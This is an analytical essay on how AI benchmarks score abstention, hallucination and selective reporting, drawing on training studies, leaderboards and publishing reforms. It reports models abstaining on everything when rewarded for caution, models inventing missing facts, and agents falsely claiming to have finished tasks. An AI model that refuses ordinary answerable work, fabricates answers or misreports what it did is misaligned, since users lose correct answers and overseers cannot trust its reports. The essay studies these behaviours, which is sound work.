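Models seem to fail to abstain partly because of how they use their confidence. Zong and colleagues ranked GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence and kept the top 56%. About 32% of those were wrong, a slightly lower share than when the model decided for itself when to abstain under the I-CALM prompt, so its decisions had not made full use of its stated confidence. On the other two models, however, the I-CALM prompt did better than the ranking.

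Moon describes similar results from RiskEval, a 2026 test by Wang and colleagues. Models abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the stated penalty, but their scores improved when the researchers afterwards applied a cut-off to the models' stated confidence. Moon also describes earlier work in which models made better choices when researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. These results suggest that evaluators who want to know what a model knows should ask for its confidence as well as let it abstain.

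Praising caution in the prompt might work in place of points, but the evidence is weak. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B the same maths problems with two kinds of prompt, one praising caution and the other praising confident, concise answers. The model made four confident errors when caution was praised and eight when confidence was. When it was set to reason at length, its accuracy was 79% under praise for caution and 67% under praise for confidence, but with a medium amount of reasoning there was no difference. Each condition had only 24 runs, so the 12-point gap amounts to three answers and could easily be chance.

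### Reasoning training can reduce abstention

A model also needs to notice when a question has no definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on this with 20 datasets. The datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some that rest on a false premise and others that leave out a necessary detail. In one example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

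Training for step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from and found that abstention fell by an average of 24%. It fell even in mathematics, which reasoning models are meant to be good at. When the researchers deleted facts needed to solve a problem, the reasoning models often made up replacements. Letting one of the models reason for longer raised its accuracy but did not improve its abstention, and sometimes made it worse. The reasoning often included doubts that the final answer did not reflect.

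The Tülu 3 models provide better evidence about the cause because their developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved while the models learned from example replies and from preferences between replies, then declined after reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' hypothesis that rewarding only correct answers teaches a model to always answer.

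A prompt describing the situations that call for abstention improved both reasoning and ordinary models. However, the models tested, which included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old. A small language model judged whether replies were abstentions, and it agreed with human markers only 88% of the time.

### Rewarding abstention in training

Developers can change the reward during training instead of relying on a prompt. The obvious approach is to reward correct answers most, abstentions less and errors least. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the reward for abstaining controls how much accuracy a model gives up to reduce hallucinations. But *KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed set of three rewards could push a model to abstain far too much, while rewarding only correct answers eliminated abstention.

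*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how this collapse happens. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat the attempts that earn more than its other attempts at the same problem. If the model learns to abstain before it learns to solve the problem, soon every attempt is an abstention. All the attempts then earn the same reward, so the model can't learn from them to answer again. When abstention earned 0.4 points, a small Qwen model from Alibaba ended up abstaining on every problem in its training set.

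Their remedy, GracefulRL, changes what training maximizes. If abstaining is worth c points, a correct answer 1 and an error 0, the new objective for each problem is

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error)

The first term falls without limit as the probability of success approaches zero, so training still strongly pushes a model that always abstains to try answering. Arora and colleagues trained one model at five levels of caution, each with its own instruction. At the lowest level, the instruction was to always attempt an answer, and at the highest it was to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing".

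On problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, the model's error rate fell from 79.1% at the boldest setting to 8.9% at the most cautious. Its success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points, a much better trade-off than any of the prompts achieved. Because the model got at most 20.9% of the problems right at the boldest setting, that drop means it gave up at least roughly 15% of its correct answers.

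Even at the most cautious setting, no more than two thirds of the answers it gave were right. Abstaining was worth 0.8 points there, so a model that never answered would have scored slightly higher. The objective helps explain this. If a model that tries a problem would solve it with probability p, the objective is highest when the model always answers if p is at least c, and answers (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time if p is lower. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.1, it would still answer 22% of the time, whereas a model maximizing its expected score would never answer. GracefulRL avoids collapse partly by allowing some guesses.

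Rewarding caution can also increase success. Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, a game in which the player uncovers squares while avoiding hidden mines. Surviving without finishing the board was the equivalent of abstaining. When survival earned half a point, the model completed 77.4% of boards and hit mines in 6.0% of games, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% when only completion counted. Without the reward, an unfinished board was worth nothing, and the model took more risks near the end. Arora and colleagues suggest that safer play also left the model with boards it could still finish. However, a reward of a quarter of a point slightly lowered the completion rate.

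### Training the model or checking its answers

A developer could also leave the model unchanged and train a separate component to decide which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares both approaches, using Qwen3-14B and trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The table shows results per 100 questions, averaged over confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%. The reinforcement learning row shows the best of four versions.

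| Approach | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 45 | 34 | 21 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 6 | 72 |
| Separate answer checker | 26 | 4 | 69 |

Reinforcement learning removed most of the errors but also more than half of the correct answers. The checker kept more correct answers, let through fewer errors, and trained faster, taking about 40 minutes per run compared with about two hours for reinforcement learning. Neither result shows what a larger training effort would achieve. The comparison between the four versions of reinforcement learning was inconclusive because results varied too much from one run to the next.

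Training changed how often the model abstained, but the model still didn't follow the threshold closely. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions answered by only 2.0 points in the version trained with a penalty that varied with the threshold, and by 2.2 points in a version trained with a fixed penalty. Moon cites training experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models also responded weakly to the stated rule. In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments, separate models each trained for one penalty did better when penalties were high.

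GracefulRL produced one model whose caution varied widely with its instructions. But the researchers trained the model on the same five instructions they later used to test it, so the result doesn't show that it could adjust to a penalty it wasn't trained on, as an open rubric can require.

### Does the caution carry over?

Training models to be careful about trivia helped only partly with other factual questions. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the checker trained on TriviaQA beat a simpler filter based on the original model's confidence. But 43% of the answers the checker let through were wrong, compared with 14.5% on TriviaQA, and it scored slightly below zero, the score for always abstaining. All four versions of reinforcement learning also scored below zero. This was partly because the marking program sometimes rejected valid answers that were worded differently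 from the expected ones. After people reviewed some of the results, the checker's score was close to zero.

The mathematics training in GracefulRL transferred better to other subjects. Arora and colleagues tested the model on AbstentionBench, whose questions cover subjects such as history and medicine. They measured abstention with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model answers questions it should decline or declines questions it should answer. The model scored 0.677 with the most cautious instruction but 0.472 with a mildly cautious one, while a standard chat model of the same size without this training scored 0.590. The benefit of the training therefore depended on the instruction.

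Models can still struggle to decline some kinds of unanswerable question even when they are trained to do so. *TIAR* (2026) describes training models to abstain on questions that can't be answered. In one set of its results, models declined at least 95% of questions with no known answer but fewer than half of those with a false premise. When asked "Why did Einstein refuse the Nobel Prize?", for example, a model has to recognise that he didn't refuse it instead of trying to explain why he did.

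How often a model declines to answer can also vary between similar tests. GPT-5 mini declined 63% of SimpleQA questions when Kalai and colleagues didn't tell it how answers would be scored, but Zong and colleagues found that it answered 97% of PopQA questions and got more than half of those answers wrong. The two teams used different prompts and perhaps different settings, and SimpleQA's questions are harder. Still, a high abstention rate on one benchmark is weak evidence that a model will be careful on another.

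### The newest models

Developers have since released more capable models than those in the *Nature* experiment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two on 9 November 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Fable first of 74 models on an index of general ability. A high rank doesn't show how a model responds to a stated penalty, so it is unclear whether the newest models would still score below zero when errors are heavily penalized.

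Even a positive score could come from knowing more, rather than from being better at recognising doubtful answers. Gemini 3 Pro was already right on about 72% of the SimpleQA questions it answered when the scoring was unstated. At a penalty of 3, a model scores above zero if more than 75% of its answers are right, so a model that knew slightly more could reach a positive score without recognising its doubtful answers any better. Asking models for their best guesses, as Zong and colleagues did, would help separate these two explanations.

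## Have leaderboards and AI developers changed what they report?

Some leaderboards and AI developers now report how often a model is wrong as well as how often it is right. Anthropic publishes a score that deducts a point for each wrong answer, and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, includes a measure of false answers in its main ranking. But that measure accounts for only 5% of the ranking, and the other 95% gives no credit for "I don't know".

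### Tests that record more than accuracy

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, sorts each reply into correct, incorrect or not attempted. Those three percentages are enough to calculate a model's score at any penalty for errors, but many reports give only the percentage correct. Kalai and colleagues note that this accuracy figure is often the headline result, although SimpleQA was not meant to be reported this way, and they cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example. In their own tests, Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of the questions correctly and declined only about 1%. A reader who saw only the accuracy couldn't tell whether the model had answered the rest wrongly or declined to answer them.

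OpenAI gave an example of fuller reporting in its 2025 post on hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues took SimpleQA results for two models from the GPT-5 system card and listed the percentages of questions each model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined to answer.

Humanity's Last Exam publishes calibration error beside accuracy, and in mid-2025 most models had a calibration error above 70%, which showed that they were badly overconfident. But accuracy remained the main measure, so a wrong answer hurt a model's ranking no more than "I don't know" did. Calibration error can also be high for a model that never makes anything up. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that was always right but always gave 0% confidence would have a calibration error of 100%.

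A revised version of the exam, HLE-Diamond, joined Artificial Analysis' main index in October 2026. It has 1,000 questions, and models are still prompted for a confidence score. But Artificial Analysis reports only the percentage of correct answers, so accurate confidence scores don't improve a model's result there.

HLE-Diamond was also a chance to try an open rubric, because it entered the index six months after the *Nature* paper proposed adding open rubrics to established benchmarks. But its prompt doesn't tell the model how wrong answers or non-answers will be scored. Artificial Analysis' published methodology doesn't mention an open rubric for any of the index's nine tests.

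### Correct minus wrong

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model and the tests it ran. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calls the net score "a primary metric" for honesty. The formula is:

net score = percentage correct − percentage wrong

The net score subtracts 1 point for each error, which is equivalent to setting a confidence threshold of 50%. Anthropic used it on three sets of obscure factual questions in English and on another set in 12 languages.

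The choice of metric affected which setting of Opus 4.6 looked best. When Anthropic had the model put more effort into each factual question, its accuracy rose but its net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) fell, so the extra effort must have added more wrong answers than correct ones.

Readers have to look for these results. The card's abstract mentions honesty tests but gives no scores. The honesty results start on page 75 of more than 200, in a separate chapter from capability results such as those for coding, mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam.

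Anthropic has kept using the net score. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, again describes it as the key metric. On Anthropic's hardest set of factual questions, 60.1% of the model's answers were right, 12.9% were unsure and 27.0% were wrong, for a net score of 33.1.

Near the front of the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also reports that, when carrying out tasks, the model is less likely than previous ones to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have finished.

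### A benchmark with a different winner

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark whose main score deducts points for errors. Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. Version 1.1 followed in October 2026 with 3,000 questions. It dropped many questions that had become too easy, so most models scored lower.

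Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* has different leaders for accuracy and net score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score of 46 places it third, behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 48.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right:

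hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly answered + not attempted)

The published scores are enough to estimate the missing figures for two of the leading models, marked "about" in the table.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly answered or declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 | 11% |

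For every 100 questions, Fable gave about 9 more correct answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Fable would therefore rank above Carbon unless the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about 0.54 points.

The hallucination rate is a poor guide on its own, since a model that declines every question has a perfect rate of zero. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The net score avoids this problem because a model that answers nothing scores zero.

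### How much of the headline rewards caution?

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks into one number. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes the index's January 2026 update as a move away from knowledge tests that had become too easy and toward harder business tasks. The update removed MMLU-Pro, one of the benchmarks that gave no credit for "I don't know", and added AA-Omniscience.

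Artificial Analysis includes two parts of the benchmark in its index, accuracy and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate), but not the net score. In June 2026, accuracy had a weight of 8% and non-hallucination 4%. The weights rose to 10% and 5% in September and were unchanged in November.

These weights can discourage guessing about as strongly as the net score does. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and declines the other 50. If it instead guesses on one of those, a right answer raises its accuracy by 1 percentage point, which adds 0.1 points to the index. A wrong answer raises its hallucination rate from 0% to 2%, which subtracts 0.1 points. The guess is worthwhile only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold is different for models with other records.

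By the estimates above, AA-Omniscience contributes about 10.3 points to Carbon's index score and about 8.4 to Fable 5.1's. That difference of about 2 points can matter for rankings near the top. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in September that Fable 5.1 led the index with 66 points, the next four models had 63, 62, 61 and 61.

Combining the two measures can lower a model's score when it answers one more question correctly. If, out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 correctly answered one that it now declines, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy. But its hallucination rate would rise, because its 22 errors would be divided by the 31 questions it didn't answer correctly instead of 32, and it would lose about 0.11 points. Using the net score in the index would avoid this penalty.

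The other eight tests give no credit for declining. In AA-Briefcase, which accounts for 15% of the index, AI agents carry out long office projects. An agent can use a tool to abandon an impossible task, but Artificial Analysis tells it not to do so "to escape difficulty" and doesn't mention any points for using the tool correctly. The agent also can't ask the user questions. If an instruction is unclear, it has to make an assumption and record it.

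Some tests punish harmful or invented work. AutomationBench-AA gives an agent zero for a task if it breaks a rule, such as changing something it should have left alone. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that isn't part of the index, gives zero for a task if the agent's documents contain a serious hallucination, even if they meet every other requirement. This is a real change to an existing benchmark, but an agent that does nothing also gets zero, so an agent with no other way to earn points still loses nothing by guessing.

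### What launches put first

A system card reaches fewer people than a launch announcement. Anthropic's June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 promoted the models' abilities in cybersecurity and life sciences, and their price, before introducing a table of benchmark results. Anthropic called Mythos 5's cybersecurity capabilities the strongest of any model. Its product page for the newer model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes it as "setting a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences". The headline of Artificial Analysis's announcement of its Fable 5.1 results gave the model's place on the index and its cost.

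The index rewards caution somewhat, but readers can't see this in the total. A model could reach 66 by knowing more or by making fewer things up. Printing the error rate beside the index would show the difference without changing any ranking.

Testers already make special rules for safety refusals. Claude Fable 5 refused some questions for safety reasons, including 9% of those in Humanity's Last Exam. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis let Claude Opus 4.8 answer the refused questions, and Fable 5 came first on the index. Fable 5's standing dropped significantly where testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. A safety refusal differs from an admission of ignorance, but this case shows that how testers treat non-answers can determine which model ranks first.

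### Is a separate hallucination test enough?

Kalai and colleagues argue that good tests for hallucinations already exist, and that even a good one has little effect when hundreds of accuracy tests reward guessing. They are responding to the view that developers just need a good hallucination test.

We can use the Intelligence Index to put rough numbers on this argument. Suppose a model gets 51 of 100 AA-Omniscience questions right and 9 wrong, and declines 40. Its developer then trains it to decline ten more, only one of which it had been getting right. The model now gets 50 right and none wrong. Its index score drops 0.1 points for lower accuracy but rises about 0.9 for a lower hallucination rate.

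Suppose the model becomes just as cautious on the other tests and gives up on a tenth of their tasks, where its guesses would have been right 10% of the time. If each of those tests simply counted successes, the model would lose 1% of the remaining 85 points, or 0.85, which would cancel the gain. If its guesses would have been right 20% of the time, the extra caution would lower its overall score by about a point.

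If a model becomes more cautious on every kind of task, it can lose more on the main scores than it gains on a separate test that rewards caution. But a developer could train a model to admit uncertainty on factual questions and still guess on other tasks, which would raise its AA-Omniscience score without lowering its other scores much. Such a model would be a better source of facts, though it might still guess when working on a legal document or a payroll task.

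Google's models may have become more cautious about facts. On SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer, instead of declining to answer, on nearly all the questions it didn't get right. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer on 11% of the questions it didn't get right, and Gemini 4 Argon on only 4%. The two benchmarks use different questions, and we can't tell from the scores why Google's models changed or whether AA-Omniscience influenced the change. Still, the low rates show that a developer can produce a cautious model while most tests still reward guessing.

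### Who could change the default?

Leaderboard operators are in the best position to change scoring first, because a new formula applies to every model at once and no developer falls behind by being the first to accept it. Artificial Analysis already grades AA-Omniscience answers as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. It released nine versions of its index between January and November 2026, so changing the formula again would be routine. Operators risk losing readers' interest, however, if the top-ranked model seems less knowledgeable than its rivals.

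When benchmark authors change the instructions or scoring, they can no longer compare new results directly with older ones. They lose less by making the change in a new edition, since new questions already make the old scores hard to compare. But authors can't control what others report. SimpleQA has recorded non-answers from the start, and developers have still advertised its accuracy figure.

Publishing error rates is much easier for a developer than training a model to be cautious. A developer that trains its model to abstain also risks scoring below its competitors on every accuracy test, unless they do the same. Developers whose models guess less can use the net score to show an advantage that accuracy hides, while those whose models guess more have a reason to keep advertising accuracy. On AA-Omniscience, Google could truthfully claim the best net score and Anthropic the best accuracy,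 so voluntary reporting may leave buyers comparing different numbers.

Buyers have the most direct interest in error rates because they bear the consequences of mistakes. A company that uses a model to suggest search terms might deduct 0.2 points for an error and prefer Fable 5.1 to Carbon, while one that answers customers' legal questions might deduct 5 points and prefer Carbon. Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular kinds of work, including one for finance that gives non-hallucination a weight of 5%, the same as in the main index. Buyers could easily ask suppliers for the percentages of correct, wrong and declined answers, though one small customer is unlikely to influence how a developer trains its models.

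A government that requires evaluations could make every developer publish its percentages of correct, wrong and declined answers. This would remove the disadvantage of publishing them first, and it would let each user decide how heavily to penalize errors. If the rule didn't name a particular benchmark, it would still work when the tests changed, which can happen quickly. Artificial Analysis, for example, dropped both GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam from its index in the autumn of 2026.

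## Where does the comparison between journals and AI benchmarks hold, and where does it fail?

AI evaluation most resembles scientific publishing in selective reporting. A company that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score is like a researcher who leaves null results unpublished. A rule that made developers publish their error rates would still let them choose which version to report. The comparison between a null result and "I don't know" is much looser. Other differences make AI evaluation easier to reform than journals in some ways and harder in others.

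### Twenty-seven private tests

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard based on votes. A visitor types a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical formula turns the results of these contests into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model at once, under aliases, and never had to publish the scores of the versions they dropped. Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

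Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 under one name and 1069 under the other, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so chance easily explains the gap. A company that could keep the higher score would still gain four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

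If those margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 10 points. On average, the best of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points, or two standard errors, too high. Singh and colleagues report larger gains from their simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

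Arena, the leaderboard's operator, replied that the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many versions as the site had capacity for. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began investigating because they thought the site was showing one of Cohere's models too rarely. Arena pointed out that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

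Arena is right that new votes help, because a model's luck in testing doesn't carry over to them. If its score combines 2,000 votes from before the company chose it with 2,000 from after, about half of the inflation remains. With 18,000 new votes, only a tenth remains. Arena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the chosen model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. New votes make reform easier than in journals, where the estimate from a lucky finding stays inflated unless somebody pays to repeat the study.

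But new votes correct only the released model's score. The programmer and blogger Willison complained that Arena's first response ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best. Readers still can't tell whether a company built one good model or picked the one that voters liked best out of 27. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting each provider to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena's published plans included neither change.

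A promise to publish every score would be the leaderboard's equivalent of in-principle acceptance. Arena could enforce it because every test happens on its own site, whereas journal editors never hear about most abandoned studies. The promise would be harder to enforce for benchmarks with public questions, because developers can run those privately as often as they like.

### Registering an evaluation in advance

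Machine-learning researchers have tried to adopt the publishing reforms directly. After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, hosted a workshop in December 2020. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment* invited papers with no experimental results. Reviewers judged the argument and the planned experiments, and authors ran the experiments after acceptance. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* announced a second round in 2021. dblp's index page for the series, *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, lists only those two. *Reproducibility* (2025) proposed that AI conferences and journals require preregistration, and noted that none currently did.

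*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) points out that the workshops were really offering registered reports, which need teams of qualified reviewers. The paper proposes a lighter process for researchers who build models to predict outcomes. These researchers normally set aside some of their data as a test set and use it once, at the end. If they adjust the model after seeing the test result and test again, the new score is no longer a fair estimate of how the model will do on fresh data.

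Under the proposal, researchers fill in one form before training, covering the question, the data and the measure of success. Before testing, they fill in another that describes the finished model and discloses any earlier look at the test data. The first form matters because the definition of success can decide the result. In one study of social media, a model could predict with nearly 100% accuracy whether a post would be shared at least 10 times, mainly because very few posts were. When researchers used the same data to predict the number of shares, they could explain only about 35% of the variation. Without the first form, someone who tried both could report only the more impressive result.

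Hofman and colleagues tried the forms with six PhD students, who had to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Five of the six saw benefits. But when asked what they would do if the test score was disappointing, three described going back to the test data, which the forms were meant to prevent. A study of six students in 90-minute sessions can't show how common this is, but it suggests that researchers need to understand why the form exists as well as fill it in.

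Hofman and colleagues expect preregistration to matter less for standard benchmarks, which already fix the data and the measure of success. They are right about the analysis, but a developer can still choose which model, prompt or run to report, as the private tests on Chatbot Arena show.

Experiments on how AI systems behave leave researchers far more room for choice. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. She ran 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis rule. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could even pick three models that gave the same result and present them as a robustness check.

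Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it more necessary, because expense no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. But low cost also makes preregistration easier to abuse, because a researcher can run every version first and then register the one that worked. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests, which deters honest people from fooling themselves but depends on researchers telling the truth.

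*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) has a stronger safeguard. Its team tested 14 existing models, registered the full procedure on 25 March 2026 and committed to repeating it on models that four companies had not yet released. Nobody could have tried the analysis on those models beforehand. Six eligible models appeared, and the team treated the first, Grok 4.20, as the confirmatory test. Researchers in most sciences would have to wait much longer for a new subject to study, so the speed of AI development makes this reform easier.

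Other recent proposals ask for disclosure but don't require anyone to register a plan in advance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to describe what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also disclose whether they recorded this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether the designers of a test published their plan before building it.

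A few teams have registered their own studies of AI evaluation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) registered an audit of academic papers that test AI models. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) registers the rules of an evaluation before running it and keeps all the negative results, but its log contains 147 amendments. Readers can inspect each change, but the number of changes suggests that a detailed plan is hard to keep to in this field.

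### Places to publish a failure

Machine learning's counterpart to PLOS ONE is *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, founded in 2022. Its reviewers judge whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some readers would be interested, and they don't require novelty. The journal has avoided the low status that hurt the null-result journals. Of the 88 journal papers that NeurIPS (2026) selected for its conference, 64 came from it, though this count doesn't show how many of them reported null results. Two series of workshops for negative results, *Insights from Negative Results in NLP* and *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, began in 2020, but a workshop paper usually counts for less than one at a main conference.

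*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) describes ten hypothetical teams that all have the same promising idea for a method, which doesn't actually work. Eight get disappointing results, the ninth gets a lucky one, and the tenth adjusts the method until it seems to win. If only the last two publish, readers see two successes and no failures. The paper proposes reporting the failures inside large studies that compare many methods, so that each failure doesn't need its own paper. A leaderboard can do the same for models. Publishing everything is much easier for a leaderboard than for a journal, since a poor score needs only one more row in a table.

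### What an abstention leaves unknown

A null result from a high-powered trial should change what we believe. Suppose a doctor thinks a drug has a 50% chance of working, and a trial with 90% power and a 5% significance level finds no effect. The chance that the drug works falls to about 10% (0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95)). If the trial had only 20% power, the same null result would lower the chance only to 46%. If the doctor instead asks a chatbot whether the drug works and it replies "I don't know", the chance stays at 50%.

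So an abstention is closer to an inconclusive study than to a well-powered null result. But if a very capable model can't find an answer, the doctor learns a little, because the answer may be obscure. And if a question has no known answer, "nobody knows" is a fact about the world and deserves full marks.

Reform of AI evaluation is harder to justify by analogy because null results and abstentions are valuable for different reasons. Journals should publish sound null results because they are informative, but an abstention deserves credit mainly because it replaces a likely falsehood. Its value therefore depends on how much harm the falsehood would have done. Abstaining also takes much less work than producing a well-powered null result, which can take a year. A model can decline every question without knowing anything.

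Evaluators also have to decide which non-answers earn credit. Ravikumar proposes giving abstention credit only when a model is uncertain of its answer, not when it refuses on safety grounds or answers partially. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still be able to answer correctly, so treating its refusal as "I don't know" would distort its scores for both knowledge and caution.

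### Why benchmarks can't reward every outcome alike

Registered reports work by rewarding every result equally. A benchmark that copied this literally would give one point for a right answer, one for a wrong answer and one for "I don't know", so every model would score 100%.

Journals and benchmarks differ because researchers who run an honest study can't control whether an effect exists, so an extra reward for finding one mostly encourages them to distort or hide evidence. Whether a model answers correctly depends on its ability, which the benchmark is supposed to measure. Abstention scoring therefore still rewards correct answers more than abstentions and changes only the amounts.

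Benchmarks are harder to reform than journals in one respect, because somebody has to set the penalty for wrong answers. A journal that accepts registered reports never has to decide how many null results are worth one positive result. But benchmark reform is easier in practice, because the operator doesn't need reviewers to approve anything in advance.

Equal treatment still has a place in AI evaluation, but it should apply to the decision to publish a score. A company could test 27 versions of a model under an excellent scoring rule and reveal only the one with the fewest errors. A penalty for wrong answers wouldn't prevent that. A promise to publish every score would, but it wouldn't stop any of the 27 from guessing.

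### The advantage of an answer key

Journals have to regulate methods because they can't check conclusions. An editor who knew which findings were true could accept those and wouldn't need power calculations or registered plans. A benchmark operator with an answer key is nearly in that position, which is the biggest advantage AI evaluation has over publishing. The operator can set the scoring so that bad guesses lower a model's expected score, without knowing how the model arrived at them.

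Benchmarks lose this advantage over journals when there is no answer key. Chatbot Arena's voters choose the reply they prefer and may not notice that a fluent answer is false, so an honest "I don't know" could easily lose to it. Evaluators of long reports or original research face the same difficulty. They may have to judge the procedure, as journals do, such as whether the model checked its sources.

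An answer key also creates a problem that journals don't have. If the questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model can score well by memorising them, so operators have to keep some questions secret or keep writing new ones. Researchers can't memorise the result of a new experiment because nobody knows it until the experiment is run.

### Training on the score

Models can respond to a score far more directly than people do. Singh and colleagues trained a model on data mixtures with different shares from Chatbot Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model, so the result doesn't show what would happen on Arena's own leaderboard. The result does show how well training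 can fit a model to one kind of test.

Researchers respond to incentives more slowly than models do, through their expectations about jobs and grants. Many also care about being right, and some publish null results that do nothing for their careers. A model trained on a score has no such motive beyond the score unless its developer trains one in. Its behaviour is therefore easier to change, since a developer can alter the reward and see the effect within hours or days, but mistakes in the reward are also more dangerous. Models have learned to abstain on everything when the reward for abstaining was too high, whereas a scientist offered credit for null results would be unlikely to stop looking for effects altogether.

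Most leaderboards don't affect models this directly, though. Ravikumar distinguishes between the rewards used in training, the scores developers use to choose which model to release, and decisions about the finished product. A new leaderboard formula affects the choice of model, but it affects training only if developers also train on the benchmark.

The comparison with researchers works well again when developers choose between candidate models. Like researchers, developers have competitors and reputations, and they can ignore a rule that doesn't affect the rankings their customers read. Reform at this stage is as hard as it was for journals, for much the same reason. It may be harder in one way, because a handful of companies make the decisions that matter and each has a lot of money at stake.

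### The case for putting surprises first

Frankel and Kasy (2022) show in *Which Findings Should Be Published?* that treating all sound results alike, as the argument so far has assumed journals should, isn't always best. They agree that publishing everything would be ideal if readers had unlimited attention. Because attention is limited, they model which results are useful enough to a decision-maker to justify the attention they take.

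Suppose a government is deciding how much to spend on a tutoring programme. It expects the programme to raise test scores by 4 points, with a standard deviation of 2, and a new study has a standard error of 2. The expectation and the study are equally precise, so the government's new estimate is halfway between 4 points and the study's result. In the simplest version of the model, the benefit of publishing is the square of the change in the estimate. If publication costs 1 unit, the journal should publish the study only when the benefit is at least 1.

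| Study's estimate | Significantly different from zero? | Government's new estimate | Benefit of publishing | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | No | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 5 points | Yes | 4.5 | 0.25 | No |
| 10 points | Yes | 7 | 9 | Yes |

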